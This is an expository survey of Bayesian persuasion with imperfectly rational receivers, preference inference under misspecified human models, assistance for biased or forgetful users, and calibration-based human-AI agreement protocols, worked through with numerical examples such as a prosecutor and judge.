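Some advisers have aims of their own and choose what to reveal by predicting how the receiver will respond. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model of this problem. The adviser commits in advance to a scheme, a rule for what message to send in each state of the world. The receiver knows the scheme, sees the message, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. Software that follows a fixed, published rule about what to show is roughly in the adviser's position.

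In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence she acquits everybody, and with full evidence she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then hears "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works.

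A graph of the chance of conviction against the judge's belief in guilt shows why the prosecutor cannot do better. The chance is 0 below a belief of 50% and 1 from there on. A scheme splits the judge's prior of 30% into several beliefs that average 30%, so the prosecutor can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. The line from the origin to the top of the step at 50% has a height of 0.6 at a belief of 30%, and no other line is higher there. Economists call this method concavification.

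The judge gets nothing out of it. She reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, as she would by acquitting everybody.

### A judge who sometimes errs

Suppose instead that the judge is Boltzmann-rational. The figures for her are an original calculation applying the Boltzmann formula to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. If she assigns probability μ to guilt, convicting has an expected utility of μ and acquitting has one of 1 − μ, so she convicts with probability σ(β(2μ − 1)).

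At β = 10, the judge almost never convicts someone she knows to be innocent, but when she is indifferent she convicts only half the time. The scheme built for a rational judge therefore yields a conviction rate of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is no better for the prosecutor than revealing everything. If he instead reports "guilty" for only 26% of the innocent defendants, the report raises her belief in guilt to 62%. She hears this report in 48% of cases and convicts in 92% of those, so the conviction rate is 0.44. On the graph, the step has become an S-shaped curve, and the best line from its left-hand end touches the curve at 62%.

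| Judge | Conviction rate, scheme built for a rational judge | Conviction rate, scheme built for β = 10 | Conviction rate, best scheme for this judge | Belief that "guilty" creates under the best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.408 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 74% |
| β = 3 | 0.319 | 0.350 | 0.357 | 71% |
| β = 10 | 0.300 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 62% |
| β = 30 | 0.300 | 0.482 | 0.522 | 56% |
| β = 100 | 0.300 | 0.482 | 0.568 | 52% |
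| Rational | 0.600 | 0.482 | 0.600 | 50% |

The prosecutor loses the most from assuming that the judge is perfectly rational when she is almost perfectly rational. At β = 100, he loses nearly half of his best possible payoff because his scheme relies on how she breaks a tie. The scheme designed for β = 10 leaves a margin above the tie, and its payoff is never more than 20% below the best possible.

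The margin also helps the judge, because a prosecutor who knows that she makes mistakes has to give her better evidence. At β = 10, she reaches the right verdict in 81% of cases under the scheme designed for her and in 70% under the one designed for a rational judge.

### Schemes for an unknown β

*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) generalises this kind of example to any number of states. The receiver is Boltzmann-rational and either accepts or declines, and the adviser gains only if she accepts. In the simpler version, acceptance is worth the same to the adviser in every state, as it would be for a shop that cares only about making a sale.

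They prove that, for any β, one of the adviser's best schemes is to rank the states by how much the receiver gains from accepting, send a single shared message for the better ones and reveal each of the worse ones exactly. (The adviser may have to split one state at the boundary, as the prosecutor splits the innocent defendants.) This scheme works because the curve is S-shaped. Where the receiver leans towards accepting, the curve bends downward, so averaging good states together raises her chance of accepting. Where she leans against, it bends upward, so the adviser does better by keeping the states apart. To prove that no scheme can do better, they draw a line that touches the curve, as in the judge's case, and use the duality of linear programming. The result holds for any S-shaped response, not just the Boltzmann formula.

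A lower β flattens the curve and moves the point of contact further from indifference, so the adviser can send the good message in fewer bad states. Feng and colleagues prove that the best scheme never becomes less informative as β falls. The last column of the table shows this for the judge.

A rational receiver declines in every bad state, so the adviser loses nothing by lumping those states together and simply recommending "accept" or "decline". With a Boltzmann-rational receiver, lumping them together can greatly reduce how often she accepts. Suppose hardly any of a shop's products are worth their price. Half are near misses, which leave the buyer 0.01 worse off, and half are terrible and leave her 3 worse off. If the shop tells her which is which, a buyer with β = 10 takes 48% of the near misses, or 24% of all products. If it labels them all "not recommended", she expects to lose about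 1.5 on each and buys fewer than one in a million. The ratio between the two purchase rates grows without limit as β rises.

What if the adviser doesn't know β at all? Feng and colleagues prove that when its payoff ignores the state, it can use the scheme built for a rational receiver, provided it reveals the bad states, and get at least half of the best possible payoff at every β. The proof treats two groups of states separately:

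- In the states that share the good message, the receiver is at worst indifferent, so she accepts at least half the time. No scheme can make her accept more than every time.
- The other states are revealed. The scheme for a rational receiver pools more states than the best scheme for any lower β, so that scheme reveals these states too, and the two do equally well in them.

No factor better than 2 can be proved for this scheme, because the values in the judge's row of the table approach 0.30 and 0.60 as β grows. Feng and colleagues leave open whether another scheme could do better in general. In the judge's case, the scheme built for β = 10 does better, staying within a factor of 1.25.

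The guarantee of half is modest, and it protects the adviser without putting a lower bound on how well the receiver does. Feng and colleagues also point out that their receiver is mathematically equivalent to a crowd of rational receivers with varied tastes who all get the same message. So a shop that misjudges β may be misjudging how much its customers' tastes differ.

### When the adviser cares about the state

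If a video platform earns more from some videos than from others, its payoff depends on the state as well as on what the user does, and Feng and colleagues' results are much less favourable. Even if the platform knows β, the simple schemes above can fall short of the best by a factor proportional to the number of states. If it doesn't know β, no scheme comes within a fixed factor of the best at every β.

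The example for this second result has only two states and can be recast in terms of videos, half of them ordinary and half sponsored. The user prefers skipping either kind, by a margin of 1 for ordinary videos and 2 for sponsored ones, so she watches only by mistake. The platform earns 1 when she watches a sponsored video and nothing otherwise.

The platform does best by hiding a fraction q of the sponsored videos among the ordinary ones, under the same message. The user's average margin against watching is then 1 + q/(1 + q). A small q makes her more likely to watch but covers few sponsored videos. The best q is close to 1/β. It is 13% at β = 10 and 1% at β = 100. If the platform uses the 13% scheme on a user with β = 100, it earns about 2,300 times less than it could. If it uses the 1% scheme on a user with β = 10, it earns 4.5 times less than it could.

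If the platform hedged by using several messages, each suited to a different β, it would have to divide the ordinary videos among them, so each message would hide fewer sponsored ones. Feng and colleagues take L values of β, each L times the one before, and show that for large L every scheme falls short of the best by a factor of at least L/5 at one of these values. Since L can be arbitrarily large, no scheme can guarantee staying within a fixed factor of the best for every β, even if the platform knows that β exceeds some minimum.

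The theorem compares ratios, so the example shows that no multiplicative guarantee is possible when the adviser doesn't know β, but it doesn't show that the adviser stands to lose anything substantial. At β = 10, even the best scheme gets the user to watch a sponsored video only about once in a million times, so a platform that earned thousands of times less would hardly notice the difference.

With two states, the adviser can limit its loss if it knows that β lies between some β₀ and K times β₀, and β₀ is large enough. It chooses at random between revealing everything and using a scheme whose shared message is cautious enough for the highest β in the range. At lower values of β, this message covers fewer cases than it could, but by a limited factor. Feng and colleagues prove that the best payoff is at most (4√(eK) + 1)² times what the adviser gets. This bound grows roughly in proportion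 to K, but it is loose. It is about 107 for K = 2, and about 58 even for K = 1, when the adviser knows β exactly and could use the best scheme.

These results assume a receiver with two actions and an adviser that never prefers her to decline. This excludes an adviser that shares the receiver's goals, which would want the doctor to order some biopsies and not others. According to Feng and colleagues, the impossibility result and the partial rescue hold without this restriction. The factor of 2 does not carry over, because it requires an adviser that is indifferent to the state. It therefore guarantees nothing for an assistant choosing between a manual page and a summary for someone it wants to help.

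### Preparing for the worst response

An adviser can also plan for the receiver's mistakes without assuming a formula for them. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, assume only that she picks some action whose expected utility is within γ of the best, and they let her pick the one worst for the adviser. The scheme built for a rational judge then yields the adviser nothing, because an indifferent judge may always acquit.

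The adviser can again fix this by adding a margin. With a small probability, it drops its original scheme and honestly recommends the action that is best for the receiver, so she has a strict reason to follow every recommendation. For γ = 0.1, the prosecutor has to raise the judge's belief in guilt to just above 55%, and his conviction rate falls from 0.60 to about 0.545. If she used the same leeway in his favour, a belief of 45% would be enough, and his conviction rate could reach 0.667.

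Chen and Lin prove in general that the adviser can secure its payoff against a rational receiver minus

γ / (probability of the rarest state × Δ),

where Δ is the smallest gap in any state between the receiver's best and second-best action. (All utilities lie between 0 and 1.) The same amount limits what the adviser can gain from her errors. For the judge with γ = 0.1 it comes to 0.33, six times the prosecutor's actual loss.

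The theorem also covers Boltzmann-rational receivers, with an extra term for their occasional larger errors. At β = 100 it guarantees the prosecutor a conviction rate of 0.41, compared with 0.57 under the best scheme, and at β = 10 it guarantees him nothing.

Chen and Lin's reassuring theorem requires every action to be the receiver's single best choice in some state. They give an example where this fails because one action is at least as good for the receiver as the other in both states. She can therefore always take that action, and the adviser's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. The video example breaks the same condition, since watching is never the user's best choice. Chen and Lin's result therefore does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, which also measures losses as a ratio rather than a difference.

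Lin and Chen (2024) later extended these results in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, which considers a receiver whose choices fall short of the best by δ on average. The adviser's loss can then be of order √δ, while its possible gain is only of order δ. With an average shortfall of 0.01, for example, the receiver could make a choice that is 0.1 worse than the best in 10% of cases, and the adviser may lose everything in each of those cases.

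The same approach works outside persuasion. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) considers a follower who may take any action less than δ worse than the best. It measures the leader's influence by Δ, the largest margin such that, for each of the follower's actions, some leader strategy makes that action best by at least Δ. If δ is smaller than Δ, the leader can choose a strategy that loses at most δ/Δ, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. To do so, the leader mixes the ideal strategy with a little of the one that most strongly favours the desired response.

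The adviser has to take this precaution deliberately. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the robust strategy does better by at least 0.25 than both the strategy designed for a perfect follower and the most cautious strategy, which assumes that the follower might do anything. Finding a robust strategy is computationally hard in general, even approximately, whereas finding the best strategy against a perfect follower is easy.

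Worst-case models require less knowledge of the receiver than the Boltzmann model, and they can describe people the Boltzmann model cannot. No positive β describes the doctor who orders a biopsy at any score above 10%, but a worst-case model with γ = 0.3 does, since a biopsy at a risk of 20% is worth 0.3 less than waiting. But such a large γ also allows many mistakes that she would never make, and the adviser has to guard against all of them.

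### Receivers who misread the evidence

The Boltzmann model leaves the receiver's beliefs accurate. De Clippel and Zhang (2022) relax this assumption, in work that *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) summarises. Their receiver forms her belief as if she first applied Bayes' rule correctly and then distorted the result in a fixed way that may depend on her prior. One example is Grether's rule, which can be written as

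odds after the message = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio of the message)^b.

Bayes' rule is the case where a and b are both 1. If b is below 1, she reacts too little to evidence.

Concavification still works for such a receiver, because the adviser can plot its payoff against the belief a Bayesian would hold. Suppose the judge has a = 1 and b = 0.5 and makes no other errors. In the original scheme, the report "guilty" is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. This report should raise her belief in the defendant's guilt to 50%, but she reaches only 40%, so she acquits everybody. To convince her, the prosecutor needs a report that would raise a Bayesian's belief to 70%. The step in his payoff graph therefore moves from 50% to 70%, and his best conviction rate is 0.3/0.7, or 43%.

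The factor of 2 does not protect against this kind of error. Even at b = 0.9, which is close to Bayes' rule, the scheme built for a Bayesian judge yields no convictions, while the best scheme yields convictions in 57% of cases. Chen and Lin's theorem does cover small errors in belief. If the judge's belief is always within a distance ε of the correct one, her choice is within 2ε of the best. Here too, a margin would prevent most of the prosecutor's potential loss.

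According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), concavification fails when the adviser can release information in stages, and the adviser's best payoff is then hard to work out even in simple settings.

An adviser can misjudge the receiver's values as easily as her reasoning. Robertson studies a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one. The prosecutor can benefit from persuasion even when her loss aversion is extreme, but only if he does not underestimate it. In a simple version, the judge considers a wrongful conviction twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and she convicts only if her belief in guilt is at least 2/3. A prosecutor who knows this gets a conviction rate of 0.45. If he thinks she considers a wrongful conviction three times as bad, the rate falls to 0.40, and if he thinks she considers the two errors equally bad,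 he gets no convictions.

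## What happens when an assistant mistakes errors for preferences?

Just as the prosecutor had to guess how much the judge minded a wrongful conviction, an assistant often has to guess what the person it is helping wants, usually from her past choices. To do this, it needs a model of how her choices depend on what she wants. If that model is wrong, the advice can be wrong no matter how long the assistant has observed her.

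Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time. An assistant that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 concludes that A is worth 1 unit more to her than B. If B is free and A costs 1.5 units, the assistant will advise her against A. But if her true β is 0.5, A is worth 2 units more to her than B, and she loses 0.5 units by following the advice.

The assistant ranked the options correctly but misjudged the size of the gap between them. This error matters here because the assistant compared the inferred gap to a price measured in a different way.

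A systematic error can also reverse the assistant's ranking of the options. Suppose A is worth 1 more to her than B and her β is 1, but B is the default, and she chooses as if it were worth 2 more than it is. She then picks A only 27% of the time, and the assistant concludes that B is worth 1 more. More data makes it more confident in this error. If it starts with equal odds on "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", then after 100 such choices it favours the wrong answer by about 10²⁰ to 1.

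If the assistant can make A the default instead, she picks A 95% of the time. The log-odds of choosing A are −1 in the first arrangement and 3 in the second. Their average, 1, is the true gap if her tendency to pick the default is a mistake. But if she finds switching a nuisance, B may be the better choice for her whenever it is the default.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot show whether a person's behaviour reflects a preference or an error. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Someone who knows what she would do in every situation still knows only the combined result, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward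 function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

Take a doctor who orders a biopsy for every patient. Her behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

- she values biopsies highly and always picks the best action
- she hates biopsies and always picks the worst action
- she wants nothing in particular and orders biopsies out of habit

An assistant that believed the first description would arrange more biopsies, and one that believed the second would cancel them.

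When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. Each of the three descriptions above needs little more than a record of the behaviour itself, so all are close to the shortest possible. A sensible account of someone's wants and biases also has an opposite of almost the same length, in which she wants the reverse and her planning works against what she wants.

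They also argue that any sensible account is much longer than the three crude ones, because it would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, but the argument about opposites doesn't depend on it.

To get any further, an assistant needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One, built into the Boltzmann formula, is that people choose better options more often, which rules out the doctor who hates biopsies. Another is that defaults should not matter. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions. Any guarantee about inferred preferences depends on these assumptions, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

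### How much damage does a slightly wrong model do?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed choice probabilities match the real ones and grows as they move apart. It measures the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

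In the worst case, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assistant's model of human behavior can produce a squared error in the inferred reward more than half as large as the largest possible. The example used to show this can be recast as a heating dial that runs from 0 to 1. A parameter θ is near 0 for people who like it cold and near 1 for people who like it hot. The assistant sees someone choose 0.9 and infers a high θ. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a window around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. Even they land in it less than once in a thousand times, so the model is almost right about everybody. Yet when someone does choose 0.9, a low θ is by far the best explanation.

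Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the observed action. They exclude such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for an option rises, someone who has come to prefer that option never turns against it again. Under this condition,

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error,

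where c measures how sharply the logarithms of the choice probabilities curve as the reward parameters change. Improving the model of the person then improves the guarantee in proportion.

In the example with the price of 1.5, the model error is 0.083 and the squared reward error is 1. If the assistant knows the gap lies between 0 and 2, then c is about 0.05 and the bound is 3.4. The pull towards the default also satisfies the condition over any limited range of utilities, but it can still reverse the inferred order because the model error in that case is much larger, at 0.46.

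Hong and colleagues also bound the model error for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. One covers short-sighted people, who discount future rewards too heavily. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The bound is 720 when the person's factor is 0.9, the model's is 0.99, there are four actions and no reward exceeds 1. A random chooser diverges from a perfect one by only 1.4.

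In simulations with several biases, small errors in the model of the human did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The assistant had to infer the pad's position, which was the unknown reward parameter. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, used it in their place, and mixed more and more of its behaviour into a model of near-perfect play. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more like the players. This is encouraging, but the assistant had only one number to infer, and the researchers designed the series of models to approach the correct one.

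### Why the Boltzmann model is more forgiving than perfect rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call a model robust to a mismatch if an algorithm using it is still certain to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one, given unlimited data. Their weaker definition counts two reward functions as equivalent if the same behaviour is best under both, while their stricter one requires both to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

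The model of perfect optimality is not robust to any mismatch under either definition. If someone picks A 73% of the time and B 27%, this model implies that she is indifferent, because a perfect chooser would pick both only if they were tied. The Boltzmann model implies that she prefers A. Whatever pattern her errors follow, the Boltzmann model identifies the best behaviour as long as every action has some chance of being chosen and the best action is always the most likely.

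Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a user, and she picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The Boltzmann model identifies the best option but treats the other two as equally good, which matters if the best one sells out. Under the stricter definition of robustness, the model is robust only to a wrong value of β. If the user is strongly drawn to the default, the model fails under both definitions, because the best option is no longer the one she is most likely to choose.

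Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Suppose a cake today is worth 10 to someone, and a health benefit in ten days would be worth 12 if she had it today. She discounts by 5% a day, so she acts as if the benefit were worth 7.2. An assistant that knows the value of the cake but assumes she discounts by 1% a day infers that the benefit would be worth only 7.9 if she had it today. It would recommend the cake even if she could have either one today.

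Small mismatches can be just as serious, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour the same way. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the error reaches about 0.5 for some reward functions, meaning the true and inferred rewards are nearly unrelated.

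This can happen because a large reward and a large loss may cancel out under the discount factor an algorithm assumes. If it assumes that a person's factor is 0.99, gaining 990 for reaching some place and losing 1,000 one step later would have no effect on what she does, so the algorithm can't determine from her behaviour whether her reward function includes such a pair. If her true factor is 0.98, the pair is worth 10, which may outweigh everything else she cares about.

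Skalse and Abate also prove that the Boltzmann model gives no guarantee if observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Mistaking one preference for the other is the largest possible error on their scale, which doesn't measure how much a person cares. In a single choice like this, an assistant that knows β can infer from the nearly even split that little is at stake, so bad advice would do little harm.

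They object that two reward functions can be close on Hong and colleagues' measure but rank all behaviour in opposite orders. They also object that log-concavity is an opaque condition. Their own negative results allow any reward function, and they accept that narrowing the range could remove some counterexamples. For instance, assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition between states carries a reward.

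The assistant can also be wrong about which options the person had. Someone who orders tea because she overlooked coffee on the menu will seem to prefer tea. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A person's errors can help an assistant infer their preferences if it models those errors correctly. A perfectly rational person always picks A over B, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 10, but a Boltzmann-rational person picks A more often the better it is, so the frequency shows the size of the gap. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. In small random decision problems, every kind except loss aversion, at the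 right strength, allowed more accurate inferences than perfect rationality did.

They found the same effect in a driving simulation, in which the assistant had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so watching her supplied only 0.004 of the 1.39 units of information needed to identify the right one. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so watching her supplied 0.70 units.

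The assistant lost this advantage when it wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, and its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether, as in the example of the default. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann assumption, even when the assistant was wrong about how strong the bias was. Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, partly because researchers can't check an inference against a real person's true rewards without first inferring those rewards in some other way.

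### Can an assistant detect a bias?

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns how often each succeeds. She picks each option with a probability equal to her current belief that it is the best. The assistant sees her choices but not the results. Suppose she mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then seems to her to succeed 70% of the time. She behaves exactly as an unbiased person would if the option really succeeded 70% of the time, so the assistant cannot tell the two cases apart however long it watches her choose.

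With confirmation bias, the more confident a person is in an option, the more of its failures she explains away. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she is confident enough, an assistant can detect this bias by making her favourite option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased person would give up on it and a biased one would carry on. The test would miss someone who overlooks some successes but notices every failure, since she would give up just as an unbiased person would. They leave open whether an assistant could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

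Diagnosing a user's bias by deliberately making her fail harms her. The proof also assumes that the assistant already knows what form the bias would take and only has to find out whether she has it. Biechy and colleagues tested the theory on simulated users and a language model, but not on people.

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually apply the Boltzmann formula with the same β to every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead have another language model estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower β for choices that are probably biased. A biased choice then counts for less, but still in the wrong direction. If three in four choices favour the biased answer, the better answer gets a higher score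 only if β for the biased choices is less than a third of β for the others.

When biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, models trained with the method preferred biased answers less often than models trained the ordinary way, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, Horter and colleagues simulated the choices, using questions designed to trigger known biases. The method also takes its normative assumption from the judging model, whose estimates determine which choices count as mistakes.

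### Advising people who reject good advice

An assistant can also try to infer a person's wants and biases together from how she responds to its advice. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) model a user who first picks her own action by the Boltzmann formula, then switches to the assistant's suggestion with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to her. A bias can make a good suggestion look bad or keep her from considering it.

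In one of their tasks, users plan a day trip, and some are "anchored", meaning they won't consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose half of all users are anchored and, independently, half like museums. Users who aren't anchored accept a museum 90% of the time if they like museums and 10% if they don't. When a user refuses a distant museum, an assistant that ignores anchoring estimates a 10% chance that she likes museums. An assistant that allows for anchoring estimates 37%, and it can learn more by suggesting a museum nearby.

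De Peuter and Kaski ran this task with simulated users and 100 sights. From the 18th interaction on, users who received advice had better trips than users of any alternative system, including one that inferred their preferences and then took over the planning. The assistant also did better when it inferred whether a user was anchored than when it assumed that all users were or that none were.

In the second task, simulated users who misjudged demand managed a stock of products. They averaged 124 points on their own, 166 when an assistant watched them and then took over, and 186 with advice. An assistant that took over with full knowledge of the reward function averaged 188. Advice also lets users ignore bad suggestions, unless a bias leads them to accept those too. But the simulated users followed the same model of behaviour that the assistant used to interpret them, which real people would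 not do.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a user with limited memory. She looks at an object in one room and then has to walk to the matching end of a corridor. At each step she may forget what she saw. When that chance is 70%, she goes back to look again, which an observer could easily mistake for a change of mind. The assistant simulates many possible users with different rates of forgetting and gives more weight to those whose actions match hers. After 100 steps, its estimate of her rate was off by less than 0.01 on average.

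Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It rarely interrupted users with good memories and often reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen. It told the most forgetful users directly what to do, since they would have forgotten a reminder at once. The impossibility result is no obstacle here, because the assistant knows the user's goal and has to infer only how good her memory is.

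Even when the goal is clear, the best course of action may be bad advice. In an example from Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a user who turns left at the first junction earns 0.5. If she turns right, she reaches a second junction, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. On her own she turns left at the first junction, and at the second she would choose at random. If the assistant always suggests turning right and she accepts each suggestion with probability α, she averages

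(1 − α)/2 + α².

At α = 0.3, this is 0.44, which is less than she earns without help. The assistant should suggest turning left at the first junction unless α is above one half.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimates how often a user accepts suggestions and what she does when she doesn't accept them. With simulated users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did about as well as an assistant given both facts in advance. In a separate test, wrong estimates hurt performance most when they greatly overstated how often the user would accept.

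De Peuter and Kaski, Zhu and colleagues, and Dieckow and Murena all tested their assistants only in simulation. They also mostly treat a user's way of deciding as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds the same assumption in much of the earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour. A person who gets advice every day may learn from it, and her choices will then change even if her preferences do not.

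## What must people do for the guarantees on repeated interaction to hold?

Someone who works with the same AI system for years builds up a track record. Some guarantees rely on this record instead of a full model of how she thinks, and require only that her statements be right often enough. Others specify what she must do in every round.

### Talking until both sides agree

The classic result concerns two perfect reasoners. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same correct prior cannot knowingly disagree. Once their estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that they can come close to agreement by exchanging their current estimates. With probability 1 − δ, they are within ε of each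 other after a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ), however complicated the subject. (Here ε and δ are simply tolerances.)

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound under much weaker assumptions about both sides. Suppose a doctor and an AI discuss patients one at a time. The AI has learned from far more cases, but only the doctor has examined the patient. The AI states a probability of disease, the doctor replies with her own, the AI revises its estimate, and they keep taking turns until two successive numbers differ by less than ε. Afterwards, both find out whether the patient was ill.

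People must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration in each round. Among all patients for whom the other side has just said v′ and the person replies v, a fraction v must turn out to be ill. For example, if the AI opens with 30% and the person replies 60%, then 60% of the patients with this exchange must have the disease. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition regardless of who is on the other side. Other people can meet it too, because it involves only the last two numbers, not the whole conversation.

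In this example, the AI's average squared error is 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33, and the doctor's is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 30% and 60%. In general, replacing v′ with the true frequency v lowers the average squared error by (v − v′)². A discussion continues only if the gap is at least ε, so each further round lowers the average squared error by at least ε² for the patients still under discussion. As long as these are at least a fraction δ of all patients, the average error over all patients falls by at least ε²δ per round. This average starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so after 1/(ε²δ) rounds the two sides have agreed on all but a fraction δ of the patients.

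With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds. It can be tightened to about 250, because a calibrated first reply from the doctor already has an average squared error of at most 0.25. But few doctors would exchange even ten messages about one patient.

The same argument shows that discussion improves accuracy. If at least a fraction δ of the discussions reach round k, the average squared error by then is at least k·ε²δ lower than for either the AI's first prediction or the doctor's first reply. At the tolerances above, this bound grows by 0.001 per round.

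The two sides can also exchange recommended actions, and stop when each estimates that the other's recommendation is at most ε worse than its own. The doctor's unspoken forecasts then have to be right on average for each pair of recommendations. If she recommends a biopsy after the AI has recommended waiting, biopsies must on average be better than waiting for such patients by as much as she expects. Average utility therefore rises by about εδ per round, and the bound falls to about 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. Agreement is also easier to reach, since forecasts of 60% and 95% can both lead to a biopsy.

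### Could a doctor meet the condition?

Software can satisfy the AI's half of the requirements. Collina and colleagues show how to make any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whatever the person says. The model makes its usual first prediction. For later rounds, it keeps a separate record for each round and each range of the person's replies, and adjusts its predictions to match the outcomes in that record.

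These records need a lot of data. If both sides used the procedure, the number of patients guaranteed to be enough grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion at the tolerances above, before constant factors. That number covers the worst case over any sequence of patients, and far fewer might be enough in practice. The round limit also doubles to 2,000 to allow for small calibration errors.

The doctor's half remains an assumption. A doctor who sticks to 60% whatever the AI's estimate will fail the test if the AI has any relevant information she lacks, because fewer than 60% of her patients will be ill when its estimate is 20%, and more than 60% when it is 90%. She will also fail if she treats the AI's estimate as independent confirmation of her own when both come from the same radiograph. The test is easier for her if they exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, because she never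 has to state a number and, with two possible actions, there are only four pairs of recommendations to get right in each round.

The condition is also weak enough that a doctor can meet it by giving up her own judgment. Suppose the AI knows only that 45% of patients are ill, and predicts 45% for every one. The doctor could do better by looking at the radiographs, but she repeats the AI's number. Her replies are calibrated, and every discussion ends immediately. The theorem holds, but it compares the discussion's outcome with her first reply, which she gives after hearing the AI, not with what she would have predicted alone.

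Even two Bayesians can agree before they have shared all the relevant evidence. Suppose a patient is ill if and only if exactly one of two tests is positive, and each test is independently positive half the time. The doctor has seen one result and the AI the other. Each estimates a 50% chance of illness, so they agree immediately, although the two results together would show whether the patient is ill. Their agreement guarantees only that they have stopped learning from each other's estimates.

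### Teams whose members are calibrated separately

Some systems involve no conversation, and either combine one answer from the person with one from the model or give each case to one of the two. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examine what happens to each member's calibration in such a team. In their model, the person and the AI each sort cases into groups and know how often each label is correct in each group. The AI reports its probabilities, but the person reports only a label, which she picks at random according to her own probabilities. Nalisnick and colleagues assume this partly because people are typically poor at stating calibrated confidence.

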